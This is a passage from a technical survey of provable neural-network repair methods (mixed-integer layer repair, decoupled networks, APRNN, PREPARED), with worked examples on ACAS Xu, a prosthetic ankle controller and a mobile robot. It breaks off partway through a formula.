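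The same method works for constraints with more alternatives. ACAS Xu's property 3 requires at least one of four scores to be lower than the score for clear-of-conflict, so the program can give each of the four a binary variable that enforces its inequality when set to 1, and require at least one of these variables to be 1. For a hidden layer, this adds few binary variables compared with those the ReLUs already need. For the output layer, it turns a convex program into a mixed-integer one.

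### How many binary variables a repair needs

The number of binary variables is the number of samples times the number of ReLU units from the repair layer onwards. The prosthesis network has three hidden layers of 32 units, and with 150 samples the counts are:

| Repair layer | Binary variables for the ReLUs |
|---|---|
| Output layer | 0 |
| Third hidden layer | 4,800 |
| Second hidden layer | 9,600 |
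| First hidden layer | 14,400 |

These are upper limits, since units that cannot switch need no binary variable. Samples outside the repair region also need binary variables, because they enter the loss.

If the layers are equally wide, each step the repair layer moves back through the network adds the same number of integer variables, so the count grows linearly with depth. Majd and colleagues (2021) write that it grows by a factor of 2^l, but their own formulation does not support this. The number of on-off combinations that the solver might have to consider does grow exponentially, from 2^4,800 for the third hidden layer to 2^9,600 for the second. *ICNN-enhanced 2SP* (2025), which deals with networks embedded in planning problems, similarly notes that the binary variables lead to exponential solution time in the worst case. In practice, as Majd and colleagues observed, Gurobi found solutions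 faster when the repair layer was closer to the output.

Majd and colleagues repaired the third hidden layer of a network with 20 units per layer on 500 samples, which requires up to 10,000 binary variables. The network computes the position of a robot arm's hand from the sines and cosines of its six joint angles, and the predicate kept the hand out of a space where a person might be working. Experience with verification suggests that thousands of binary variables should be too many. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that the exact encoding generally stops giving accurate bounds once a network has hundreds of units that might switch, even with Gurobi.

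Mixed-integer optimization probably handles repair better than verification for two reasons. First, each input is fixed in repair and only the weights change, whereas in verification the input ranges over a whole region. If the weights change little, most units stay on or off as before. Second, a repair needs only one setting of the weights that satisfies the constraints, even if it isn't the best one, while verification needs a proof that covers every case.

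Repairing the output layer avoids the problem altogether. On the ACAS Xu network N₂,₉, Majd and colleagues used a verifier to find violations of property 8 and then repaired two groups of faulty points by changing the output layer. The largest weight changes were 0.000098 for one group and 0.00114 for the other. They report that the repair corrected the faulty points in both groups, but this does not prove that the property holds on the whole region.

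### The prosthetic ankle

The prosthesis experiment is a harder test, because a person walks on the repaired device. Majd and colleagues repaired the controller separately for each of three constraints: a fixed bound on the ankle angle, a limit on how fast the control signal may change, and the if-then rule about the femur. They changed a middle layer for the rate limit, according to the companion workshop paper, *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023).

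NNRepLayer fixed 99% of held-out violations of the fixed bound, compared with the 98% already given for the rate limit and 93% for the if-then rule. Repairing the network at 150 points did not fix the remaining violations.

The if-then rule may have the lowest figure partly because of its gap. Suppose the repaired network outputs an ankle angle of 0 for one sample and 4 for another, both of which are allowed. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere on the straight line between the two inputs its output must be 2, which the rule forbids. The rule applies along the whole line because the femur angle stays between −2 and −0.5. A repair that uses both sides of the gap therefore leaves violations in the region, though they matter only if real walking produces such inputs. To satisfy the rule on the whole region, a repair would have to keep every output there on the same side of the gap.

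Majd and colleagues compared NNRepLayer with fine-tuning, retraining and REASSURE, a formal repair method that adds small patch networks without changing the original weights. Retraining matched NNRepLayer on the rate limit but not on the if-then rule.

These comparisons deserve some caution because Majd and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves. Fine-tuning and retraining depend on the learning rate, the stopping point and the hand-assigned labels for the faulty inputs. Different labels might have improved or worsened their results, particularly on the if-then rule, where whoever labels each sample must also choose a side of the gap.

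Majd and colleagues also tested repaired controllers in ten-minute walks on the device, and present the results as evidence that repair produces safe controllers. A walking test can expose problems that the held-out data miss. The network takes its own recent outputs as inputs, so a repair changes its later inputs, and the user may also adjust their gait to the new ankle movement. The recorded data reflect neither effect. However, ten minutes of walking covers only a small sample of the conditions a prosthesis would meet in daily use.

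The method becomes slow on larger networks. In one run, Majd and colleagues tried to repair a network with 256-unit hidden layers and stopped the solver after ten hours. With 150 samples, a single layer of that width needs up to 38,400 binary variables. If the solver has found weights that satisfy every constraint by the time it is stopped, those weights are a valid repair, though the solver has not proved them optimal. If it has found none, the user cannot tell whether the layer cannot be repaired or the search was too short. In 2021, Majd and colleagues had already named the number of integer variables as the main thing to reduce, either by relaxing some of them or by choosing the samples more efficiently.

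### Steering a robot around an obstacle

A fixed bound on an output is easy to write down, but many safety rules concern what happens later. For example, a mobile robot must not hit an obstacle, but whether a given speed is safe depends on the situation. Majd and colleagues use a control barrier function, a standard tool from control theory, to turn such a rule into a linear predicate.

Their robot has a position (p, q) and a heading θ. A network with two hidden layers of ten units reads these three numbers and sets the forward speed v and the turning rate ω. It learned to imitate an expert controller that drives the robot to the origin. The researchers then placed a round obstacle of radius 0.2 at (−1.5, −3) and defined

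h = (p + 1.5)² + (q + 3)² − 0.04,

which is positive outside the obstacle, zero at its edge and negative inside. The robot stays outside if h never falls below zero. A sufficient condition is that h never falls faster than γh, where γ is a chosen constant that is not negative. As the robot approaches the obstacle, h shrinks, and so does the rate at which it may keep shrinking.

The rate of change of h follows from the robot's motion, which gives the predicate

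2v[(p + 1.5) cos θ + (q + 3) sin θ] + γh ≥ 0.

At a sampled state, p, q and θ are known numbers, so the predicate is linear in v, the only unknown. With γ = 1 and the robot heading straight for the obstacle, the predicate limits v to 0.48 at a distance of 1 from the centre, to 0.21 at a distance of 0.5, and to 0 at the edge. It does not limit the forward speed of a robot heading away.

The safety constraint alone would allow the robot to stop and never reach its goal. Majd and colleagues therefore add another linear inequality, which requires the robot to keep moving closer to the origin. They let the solver relax this inequality by a small amount where it conflicts with the safety constraint, so safety takes priority over progress.

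They repaired the output layer using 100 reference trajectories. In simulation, the repaired controller avoided the obstacle. It slowed the robot near the obstacle and behaved more like the original controller the farther away the robot was. The largest weight change was 2.45, thousands of times larger than in the ACAS Xu repairs, although the two networks have different scales.

Barrier functions partly answer the objection by Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues that output constraints act too late for controllers. Here the speed limit tightens well before a collision, but such a simple barrier function works because the robot can change its speed instantly. A car needs time to brake, so its barrier function would have to account for speed and braking distance, and finding such a function is often the hard part. The predicate above contains no ω, so it protects the robot by limiting its speed,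 and any change in steering comes from the training loss.

### What the repair guarantees

If the solver returns a solution, the repaired network satisfies the predicate at every sampled input in the repair region, up to the solver's numerical tolerance. Given enough time, the solver finds a repair of the chosen layer for those samples whenever one exists within the cap on the weight changes. These guarantees do not cover inputs between the samples.

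In the robot example, the mathematical result behind barrier functions requires the inequality to hold at every state outside the obstacle, but the repair enforces it only along the sampled trajectories. The evidence that the robot avoids the obstacle on other trajectories comes from simulation.

The objective adds to the risk because it pulls outputs towards their old targets. If the target ankle angle in the training data is 26 degrees and the limit is 24, the optimal repair often gives exactly 24 at that sample, and a nearby input may then give 24.1. Tightening the limit to 23.5 during the repair would leave a margin around each sample but reduce accuracy somewhat, and the user would still have to show that the margin is wide enough. The companion workshop paper instead adds a verifier, which checks the network after the repair.

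Mixed-integer repair can also cover whole input regions if the program contains bounds on the frozen layers' outputs. Ma and colleagues do this in ProF, which repairs classifiers that treat similar people differently because of a sensitive attribute such as gender or age. For each biased case, the repair region contains all inputs that differ from it in the sensitive attributes, and optionally slightly in the others. The repaired network must give the same decision throughout that region.

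ProF first uses gradient descent to adjust the earlier layers so that similar people produce similar inputs to the final layer, but this step provides no guarantee. ProF then holds those layers fixed, computes bounds that contain all their possible outputs on the region, and uses a solver to change the final layer so that every value within the bounds leads to the same decision.

This is again a "for all" condition, which a solver cannot handle directly. Ma and colleagues remove it with linear programming duality. For any given final layer, finding the lowest score within the bounds is a minimisation problem. Every feasible solution to the dual of this problem gives a lower bound on the minimum, so one dual solution with a value of at least zero proves that the score never drops below zero. The solver can search for that solution and the new weights at the same time, which turns "for all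 inputs" into another "there exists".

On four datasets, ProF reduced unfair decisions by an average of 95.93% across the full data and 93.16% across the whole input space, while the best rival method reached 71.44% and 72.67%. These figures include inputs outside the repair regions, where ProF gives no guarantee. Its guarantee also depends on how tight the bounds are. Simple interval bounds include combinations of values that no real input produces, and the solver would have to correct those as well, so Ma and colleagues use more precise bounds that track how the values depend on the inputs. Even these bounds can be too loose for the solver to find a repair that exists. The method of Majd and colleagues always finds a repair if there is one in its search space, but it covers only the points it samples, whereas ProF's guarantee covers whole regions.

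## Turning single-layer repair into a linear program by separating switching from values

In mixed-integer repair, every ReLU that might switch on or off adds to the solver's work. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by changing the network so that the ReLUs keep their original on-off pattern for every input, and repair changes only the values that pass through them. Repairing any single layer, including a hidden one, then becomes a linear program (LP).

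### The two jobs of a weight

Take the toy network with three hidden units again. For x ≥ 0 its first unit is off, and the other two give

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

Doubling the weight on x in the third unit turns it into ReLU(2x − 1). On the right-hand piece of the graph, the output now rises as x − 1 instead of staying at −1. The unit also turns on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, so the right-hand piece now covers inputs that were in the middle piece. At x = 0.75, for example, the output changes from −0.75 to −0.25.

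A weight in a ReLU network sets both the value a unit passes on and where the unit switches. A mixed-integer solver has to consider so many cases because weights affect the switching.

### Two copies of the network

A decoupled network splits these jobs between two copies of the original, the activation channel and the value channel. Each hidden unit has a twin in the other copy. To compute the output for an input x, the program first runs the activation channel as an ordinary network and records which units are on. It then runs the value channel on the same x. Regardless of its input's sign, a hidden unit in the value channel passes that input on unchanged if its twin is on and outputs zero if its twin is off. The value channel's output is the network's output.

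In symbols, let Vᵢ and cᵢ be the weights and biases of value layer i. Let Dᵢ(x) be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of layer i that is on in the activation channel and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then

v₀ = x, vᵢ = Dᵢ(x)(Vᵢvᵢ₋₁ + cᵢ) for each hidden layer i, y = V_{L+1}v_L + c_{L+1}.

Before the repair, both channels contain the trained weights, so the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. Twins receive the same number, which is multiplied by 1 if it is positive and by 0 if it is negative, as in a ReLU. The repair edits only the value channel, after which twins can receive different numbers. A value unit may then receive −1 and pass on −1 because its twin is on, whereas an ordinary ReLU would output 0.

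The construction also works for smooth activation functions. Each value unit then uses the tangent to the activation function at the input of its twin in the activation channel. If a tanh unit in the activation channel receives −1, its twin in the value channel computes −0.76 + 0.42(z + 1) for its own input z. The tangent equals the activation function at the point where they touch, so the decoupled network again starts out identical to the original.

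### Why the output is linear in one layer's weights

Fix an input x and let only the weights and biases of value layer j change. As in any single-layer repair, no unknown multiplies another, so only switching could make the output nonlinear. But the activation channel contains none of the unknowns, so every matrix Dᵢ(x) is constant and no unit can switch. The output of value layer j is then affine in the unknowns, and each later layer applies a fixed affine map to what it receives. The network's output is therefore an affine function of the unknowns. If the list Δ holds the changes to layer j,

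N′(x; Δ) = N(x) + J(x)Δ.

The Jacobian matrix J(x) shows how much each output changes per unit change in each weight, and standard software computes it by automatic differentiation. The same formula holds for an ordinary ReLU network only until the changes are large enough to switch a unit on or off. *WARP* (2026), a repair method for transformers, uses a formula of this kind without decoupling, so it must recompute the formula and solve again after each step.

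Point repair follows directly. If the predicate at x is Ay ≤ b, the program adds the inequalities

A(N(x) + J(x)Δ) ≤ b

for every x on the list, and an LP solver finds the Δ with the smallest sum of absolute changes or the smallest largest change. The LP has one row for each inequality and one unknown for each weight and bias in the layer, and solvers can handle it in polynomial time. If it has no solution, no change to that layer's value weights satisfies the predicate at all the listed points.

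Repairing a hidden layer of an ordinary network is NP-hard even at a single point. The LP does not contradict this, because the decoupled network has a different set of possible repairs, including some that are impossible in the ordinary network. For example, suppose the network with two hidden units from the earlier sections, which returns ReLU(x), must output at most −0.1 at x = 0.2. Changing the hidden layer of the ordinary network cannot achieve this, because the output is a ReLU and is never negative. In the decoupled network, lowering the unit's value bias by 0.3 is enough.

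An ordinary network can also meet some constraints that a decoupled repair cannot. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three inputs, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, in one linear region. The output must be at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3 and at most 0.5 at 3.5. A decoupled repair doesn't change the activation pattern, so the output stays on a straight line across the region. Its value at 3 is then the average of its values at 2.5 and 3.5, which is at most 0.45 if the conditions at those points hold. No edit to the value channel can therefore satisfy all three conditions, but an ordinary network can do so by switching a unit between the points. An infeasible LP shows only that the layer has no decoupled repair.

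### A worked repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the method on the toy network, which originally returns −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repaired network must return a value between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5 and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. Only the hidden layer may change.

Let Δ₂ be the change to the second unit's weight on x, Δ₃ the change to the third unit's weight on x, and Δ₄ the change to the third unit's bias. The first unit is off at both points, so changing it would have no effect. At x = 0.5 only the second unit is on, and at x = 1.5 the second and third both are, which gives

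N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

The requirements become

0.6 ≤ Δ₂ ≤ 1

0.8 ≤ −1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 1.

The sum of the absolute changes is smallest when Δ₂ is as small as possible, because Δ₃ or Δ₄ would have to offset any increase in it. With Δ₂ = 0.6, the second line becomes 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≥ 1.7. A change in Δ₃ has 1.5 times the effect of the same change in Δ₄, so the smallest total comes from Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.133 and Δ₄ = 0. The total change is about 1.733, and the repaired network returns −0.8 and −0.2 at the two points.

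Both outputs lie exactly on their limits, as usually happens at the optimum of an LP. A computer has to round 1.1333…, and rounding it to 1.13 would give −0.205 at x = 1.5, which breaks the rule. Wurm's warning applies here, since it concerns tools that solve over continuous weights and then round. Requiring −0.19 instead of −0.2 during the repair would leave room for the rounding error.

### Why the repaired function jumps

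Between 0 and 1 only the second unit is on, and the repaired network returns −1.6x. Above 1 the third unit is on as well, and the output is

−1.6x + 2.133x − 1 = 0.533x − 1.

The repaired network's output approaches −1.6 as x approaches 1 from below, and is about −0.467 just above 1. The original network is continuous and returns −1 at x = 1, but the repaired one jumps by 1.133 at that point, which does not appear in the predicate.

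In an ordinary network, a unit's input is zero when it switches on, so switching on adds nothing at first. In the decoupled network, the twin in the activation channel still switches at x = 1, but the edited value unit receives 2.133 − 1 = 1.133 there, so the output jumps by 1.133. Minimising the largest change instead of the sum of the changes gives 0.6, 0.68 and 0.68, and the jump grows to 1.36.

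Because the toy network is small, this repair can be compared with the smallest ordinary repair of the same layer, which has a total change of 1.9 (Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.2 and Δ₄ = −0.1). The ordinary repair moves the third unit's switching point from 1 to 0.5 and keeps the function continuous, but finding it requires separate cases for the third unit being on and off at x = 0.5. Decoupling avoids these cases and finds a slightly smaller change, but it makes the function discontinuous.

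Jumps matter less for a classifier, whose decision already changes abruptly at class boundaries, than for a controller, which could respond to a tiny change in a sensor reading with a large change in its command. Repairing the output layer creates no jumps, because the two channels still compute the same value for every hidden unit. The user can then merge the channels back into an ordinary network.

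### From points to regions

The fixed activation pattern also solves the main difficulty of region repair, which is that changing a hidden layer moves the corners of the linear regions. In a decoupled network, the corners depend only on the activation channel, which the repair does not change.

Within one linear region of the original network, every Dᵢ(x) is constant. The value channel is then a chain of affine maps, so the output is affine in x whatever the value weights are. Suppose the predicate Ay ≤ b must hold for every input in a polytope P. The linear regions cut P into smaller polytopes. Every point in such a piece is a weighted average of the piece's corners, so its output is the same weighted average of the outputs at those corners. If the outputs at the corners all satisfy Ay ≤ b, any weighted average of them does too. A repair therefore satisfies the predicate throughout a piece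 exactly when it does so at the piece's corners.

Sotoudeh and Thakur call these corners key points. Region repair reduces to point repair on the key points, and the LP again returns the smallest change to the layer or proves that the layer has no decoupled repair. Region repair is hard in general because the constraint must hold at every point in the region, and this reduction replaces that requirement with constraints on the key points alone. The reduction requires a piecewise-linear activation function, such as ReLU. A tanh network has no linear regions, so the method offers only point repair for it.

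Neighbouring pieces share corners, and because the repaired function may jump, the list must include a shared corner once for each piece. Take the rule from the start of the report, that the toy network's output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The interval contains parts of two linear regions, which meet at 1. The key points are 0.5, 1 approached from the left, 1 approached from the right, and 1.5:

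| Key point | Repaired output, which must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ |
| 1, from the left | −1 − Δ₂ |
| 1, from the right | −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ |
| 1.5 | −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ |

The condition at 0.5 requires Δ₂ to be at least −0.2, and the condition on the left of 1 requires it to be at most −0.2. So Δ₂ = −0.2, and the other two conditions hold without any change to the third unit. The repaired output falls from −0.4 at x = 0.5 to −0.8 at x = 1, then rises to −0.7 at x = 1.5. This repair happens to be continuous because the edited unit switches at x = 0, where its input is zero whatever its weight. Without the condition on the right of 1, the LP could have returned a repair under a different rule whose output jumped out of the permitted range just after x = 1.

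### Finding the corners

To list the key points, the program must first find the linear regions. It can do this layer by layer, as Sotoudeh and Thakur explain in *SyReNN* (2021), their tool for this task. The program starts with the whole repair region as a single piece. For each unit of the first layer, it computes the unit's input at the corners of the piece. If the input is positive at some corners and negative at others, the unit switches inside the piece, and the program cuts the piece along the line where the input is zero. When no unit of the layer switches inside any piece, the program moves on to the next layer. The network up to that layer is affine on each piece, so the next cuts are straight too.

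In the toy network, the third unit's input rises from −2 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 2. It reaches zero two thirds of the way along, at x = 1, which is one of the two boundaries. In two dimensions the pieces are polygons, and the program finds each new corner the same way, by interpolating along an edge.

The number of linear regions grows exponentially in the worst case, but Sotoudeh and Thakur did not encounter this in practice on lines and two-dimensional slices. They cite theoretical results indicating that a network with m units should have on the order of mⁿ linear regions on an n-dimensional polytope. Ignoring constant factors, an ACAS Xu network with 300 units would have about 90,000 regions on a two-dimensional slice and over 2 trillion on the full five-dimensional input. They therefore limit their region repairs to one- and two-dimensional sets.

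### Three experiments

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on an image classifier, a digit classifier and an ACAS Xu network, and compared it with fine-tuning. The table gives drawdown and generalization in percentage points.

| Experiment | Method | Drawdown | Generalization | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, 752 photographs | Decoupled repair, best layer | 5.3 | not measured | 8.5 min |
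| | Fine-tuning, two batch sizes | 13.4 and 15.4 | not measured | 153 and 82 min |
| Digits, 100 fog lines | Decoupled repair, second layer | 2.4 | 42.9 | 10.9 min |
| | Decoupled repair, last layer | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18.4 s |
| | Fine-tuning, better learning rate | 3.2 | 60.0 | 1.6 s |
| ACAS Xu, ten slices | Decoupled repair, last layer | 0 | 94.69 | 21.2 s |
| | Fine-tuning | 11.9 | about 96 | stopped after 78 min |

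The SqueezeNet experiment was a point repair. The researchers reduced the network to nine classes, so each photograph gives eight inequalities and the full set gives 6,016. They also ran smaller repairs with 100, 200 and 400 photographs, and found a repair for each of the ten layers. The best drawdown in those runs ranged from 1.1 to 5.1 points, compared with 8.2 to 13.8 for fine-tuning.

The 8.5 minutes cover only the layer that turned out best. A user who didn't know which layer to repair would have had to try all ten, which took 4 hours and 10 minutes in sequence or 1 hour and 26 minutes in parallel. The choice matters because repairing the worst layer lost 58.8 points. The researchers also picked the best layer using the same 500 or so ordinary images they used to measure drawdown, so the result looks a little better than it would on fresh images. Even so, the gap to fine-tuning is wide,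 at 5.3 points (about 26 of those images) compared with 13.4 points (about 67).

In the digit experiment, the 100 fog lines produced 16,024 key points, or about 160 per line. Each piece of a line has two ends, so a typical line crosses about 80 linear regions. Finding all the regions took one second. For the second layer, the LP solver took almost all of the remaining time because that layer has about ten times as many weights as the last one. The researchers did not try repairing the first layer, which takes all 784 pixels as input and would have given the LP far more unknowns.

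On the digits with 100 lines, fine-tuning at the better of the two learning rates beat the last-layer repair on both drawdown and generalization. Compared with the second-layer repair, it lost 0.8 points more on clean digits and gained 17 points more on foggy ones. With ten lines, the second-layer repair was better on both measures. Fine-tuning at the other learning rate was much worse, with a drawdown of 31.4 points for 100 lines. In this experiment, the main reasons to prefer decoupled repair are therefore its guarantee for every image on the lines and not having to search for a learning rate, more than its average accuracy.

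The ACAS Xu experiment used N₂,₉ and property 8, which concerns a five-dimensional box of inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur picked ten random two-dimensional slices of the box that contained violations and repaired the network on all of them at once. The slices produced over 150,000 key points, but the output layer has only 255 weights and biases, so the LP had many constraints and few unknowns. Solving it took 7 of the total 21.2 seconds. For every other layer, the solver proved that no repair existed.

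To measure generalization, Sotoudeh and Thakur collected 5,466 violations from slices that the LP had not included. The repair corrected 5,176 of them and introduced no errors on 5,466 other inputs that the original network had handled correctly. The repaired network still breaks property 8 on the remaining 290 points. Fine-tuning left only 216 violations, but it damaged correct behaviour and failed on some of the repair points. When they fine-tuned only one of the last two layers and stopped early, the network corrected all 5,466 violations with a drawdown below 1%, but it still misclassified between 10 and 50 of the sampled repair points.

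Decoupling played no part in the ACAS Xu result, because the repair changed only the output layer, which can be changed the same way in an ordinary network. Reducing each slice to its key points made the repair possible. Decoupling was needed for the hidden-layer repairs of the two image classifiers and for the hidden-layer attempts on the ACAS Xu network, all of which failed.

### An outside test

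Fu and Li (2021), who developed REASSURE, the rival method that adds patch networks, report less favourable results on a related network in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. Their test network, a simplified collision-avoidance system with three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units, broke a rule in 87 linear regions where it should have advised "strong right". Decoupled repair of the first hidden layer corrected all 87, but accuracy on the training data fell from 97.9% to 85.6%. When Fu and Li repaired only 10, 20 or 50 of the regions, between 4% and 8% of the regions that had correctly advised "strong left" in the mirror-image situation became faulty.

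The two experiments probably differ so much because only one of them required the LP to preserve correct behaviour. Sotoudeh and Thakur imposed the rule on whole slices, where the network was already right almost everywhere. Of the points they sampled from the slices for fine-tuning, the original network got only three wrong. Most of their constraints therefore protected correct behaviour. Fu and Li gave the LP only the faulty regions, so only the small size of the weight changes protected the rest. They could have added correct regions to the repair set, but this would have made the LP larger.

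The test also shows that the limit of two dimensions comes from the computation needed to find and describe the regions, since the theory holds in any number of dimensions. Fu and Li used other software to find the 87 faulty regions of their three-dimensional input and list each region's corners. Listing the corners took 25.3 seconds, while solving the LP took 0.7 seconds.

### Predicates, memory and architecture

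An LP cannot express a predicate with an "or", so the user has to choose one of the alternatives beforehand. For property 8, Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the alternative that the original network ranked higher at each key point.

The chosen advisory must be the same at all corners of a piece. Suppose the scores for clear-of-conflict, "weak left" and "strong right" are 0, 10 and 1 at one corner and 10, 0 and 1 at another. The network selects the advisory with the lowest score, so both corners obey property 8. Halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 1, so the network selects "strong right", which the property forbids. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe choosing an advisory separately for each point and do not mention this condition, so their guarantee for whole slices depends on the choices having agreed within each piece. Choosing one advisory per piece would ensure that they agree.

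Different linear regions can satisfy different alternatives in a constraint, so the jumps between regions are occasionally useful. If an ankle angle must be at most 1 degree or at least 3, a decoupled network could stay below the gap in one linear region and above it in the next, which a continuous network cannot do. But a prosthesis whose target angle jumped by two degrees at the boundary would be a poor solution.

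The size of the LP limits the method on large networks. Tao and colleagues, including Thakur, reimplemented decoupled repair, but it ran out of memory when they tried to correct 50 images on two image classifiers, ResNet152 and VGG19, which have 60 million and 144 million weights and biases. With 1,000 classes, 50 images give almost 50,000 inequalities, so the LP for a layer with a million weights could contain up to 50 billion coefficients.

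The repaired network also has a nonstandard architecture. The simplest implementation stores twice as many weights, although storing the original network and the one edited layer is enough. The repaired network also runs more slowly, because the computer has to evaluate both channels. Tao and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds for 10,000 digit images, compared with 0.2 seconds for the original. More seriously, software written for ordinary ReLU networks, including most verifiers, has to be modified before it can read the repaired network. Copying the edited weights into the activation channel would restore the usual form, but it would also move the switching points and void the guarantee. Sotoudeh and Thakur left converting the result back to an ordinary network as future work, and Tao and colleagues later developed a method that keeps the original architecture.

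## Guaranteeing a whole region without changing the architecture

An ordinary ReLU network has only one set of weights, so editing a hidden layer can switch units on or off. To guarantee a whole region, a method must either keep units from switching within that region or find output bounds that hold however the units switch. APRNN takes the first approach, and the later tools PREPARED, ProRepair and ProF take the second.

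### Holding the activation pattern constant

Tao and colleagues built APRNN, which takes a network, one or more polytopes described by their corners, and a linear predicate for each polytope. It returns new weights and biases for the same network, or reports failure. They illustrate it on a network with one input and three hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(−x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 2), h₃ = ReLU(0.5x), y = 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ + h₃ − 0.5.

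The output must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 for every x from −1.5 to −0.5, and between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. Correcting the output only at the four endpoints does not guarantee this. One such repair returns 0.35 at x = 1.5 and 0.4 at x = 3, but 0.532 at x = 2, because the second unit switches on there and bends the graph. Correcting the endpoints is enough for the first interval, because no unit switches inside it.

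APRNN moves the bend out of the second interval. Let a₂ and c₂ be the second unit's new weight and bias. The program requires the unit to be off at both ends:

1.5a₂ + c₂ ≤ 0

3a₂ + c₂ ≤ 0

The unit's input is affine in x, so if it is at most zero at both ends, it is also at most zero between them. APRNN adds a similar inequality for every unit at every vertex of each polytope. It decides whether each unit should be on or off by copying the activation pattern of one reference point per polytope.

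The resulting LP changes the second unit to ReLU(0.75x − 2.25), which switches on only at x = 3. It also lowers the third unit's weight to 0.333, because the objective counts changes in the output as well as changes in the weights. The network is now affine on each interval, but it still returns 0.5 at x = 3. A second LP changes the output layer to

y = 0.2h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 0.6h₃ − 0.2,

which returns 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 at the four ends. The rule therefore holds throughout both intervals.

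The same argument works layer by layer in a deep network. If no unit in the first layer switches inside a polytope, the inputs to the second layer are affine there, so any input with the same sign at every corner keeps that sign throughout. If no unit in any layer switches, the whole network is affine on the polytope, and a linear predicate that holds at the corners holds everywhere inside. APRNN forces the polytope into a single linear region, so it needs to check only the polytope's own corners, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur's method for decoupled networks has to check the corners of every linear region inside the polytope.

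### What APRNN edits, and when it fails

Each LP frees the weights of one layer k and the biases of layer k and all later layers. The later biases do not create products of unknowns. For example, if layer k is the second-last hidden layer, the output is

y = W_{k+2}D_{k+1}(W_{k+1}D_k(W_kx_{k−1} + b_k) + b_{k+1}) + b_{k+2}.

The constraints fix the on-off matrices D_k and D_{k+1}, and the later weights W_{k+1} and W_{k+2} are frozen, so every unknown is multiplied only by constants. According to Tao and colleagues, letting the extra biases change improves the repairs in practice.

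The layers before layer k must already be affine on the polytope. If a unit in one of them switches inside the polytope, the values that reach layer k from interior points may lie outside the convex hull of the values from the corners. The user can fix this by running several LPs in sequence. The earlier LPs only stop units from switching, and the last one enforces the predicate. Each LP can change the weights of only one layer, but the full repair may change several layers, as in the example.

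APRNN also works with some activation functions that have curved parts. Hardswish, for example, outputs zero when its input is at most −3, returns its input unchanged when the input is at least 3, and is curved in between. APRNN requires each unit's input to stay in one of the two straight parts throughout the polytope.

If an LP has no solution, APRNN reports failure. This proves that no repair exists for the chosen activation patterns and sequence of layers, but another choice might have worked.

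The fixed pattern severely restricts the network on a large region, because a network with thousands of bends has to become a single affine function there. The user can split the region into smaller polytopes, each with its own pattern, but the benefit is limited because a unit that is on in one piece and off in the next must have an input of exactly zero on the whole face between them. Unless the unit's boundary can be moved to that face, the unit must be on in both pieces or off in both.

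### Why corners limit the dimension

APRNN's running time is polynomial in the number of corners, but a box in which d inputs vary has 2^d corners. That is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, 65,536 for 16 inputs, and about 10^236 for all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. The LP needs an inequality at each corner for every ReLU unit from layer k onwards. With 100 such units and 16 varying inputs, there are more than 6.5 million inequalities.

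The difficulty comes from the number of corners, so some regions in high-dimensional space are easy. A line from a clean image to its foggy version has two corners, however many pixels the images have. But robustness requirements usually cover a box, in which every pixel can vary a little independently, and the number of corners of a box grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement*, tested how APRNN performs as more inputs vary. They used a digit classifier with hidden layers of 100 units, let a chosen number of pixels vary by up to 0.1, and required the right class for every image in the resulting box. With fewer than ten varying pixels, APRNN lowered accuracy by at most 1.28 percentage points. Of the 20 repairs they attempted with 16 varying pixels, one failed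 because its LP had no solution and another because it ran out of memory. The successful repairs lowered accuracy by up to 20.13 points, and the average run took more than 12,000 seconds. On classifiers for traffic signs and small colour photographs, APRNN lowered accuracy by about 8 to 9 points with only eight or nine varying inputs.

APRNN does better when the repair set is a list of points, each treated as a polytope with one corner. Tao and colleagues used it on the large image classifiers VGG19 and ResNet152, where decoupled repair had run out of memory. But APRNN was slower when Ma, Wang and colleagues repaired smaller digit classifiers on 100 corrupted images, taking 269 seconds on average while decoupled repair took 9.

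### Limits that are linear in the weights

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents PREPARED, a tool that takes a network, a polytope of inputs and a polytope of permitted outputs. PREPARED avoids listing corners by solving one LP whose variables include the new weights and upper and lower limits on each unit's value. The inequalities keep these limits valid for any weights the solver chooses.

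Take one unit, ReLU(wx + b), where the input x can be anything between the constants l and u, and w and b are unknown. The product wx is greatest at x = u if w is positive and at x = l if w is negative. The LP does not need to know the sign of w, because

p ≥ wl and p ≥ wu

make p an upper limit on wx in either case. Similarly, q is a lower limit if q ≤ wl and q ≤ wu. All four inequalities are linear in w because l and u are constants. The unit's input then lies between q + b and p + b.

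An upper limit P on the unit's output follows from two more inequalities:

P ≥ p + b and P ≥ 0.

The solver may choose a larger P than necessary, but the limit is still valid.

The lower limit is harder. The unit's smallest possible output is at least q + b or zero, whichever is larger. A lower limit Q could therefore be any number that is at most q + b *or* at most zero, and an LP cannot express this "or". PREPARED instead sets

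Q = s(q + b),

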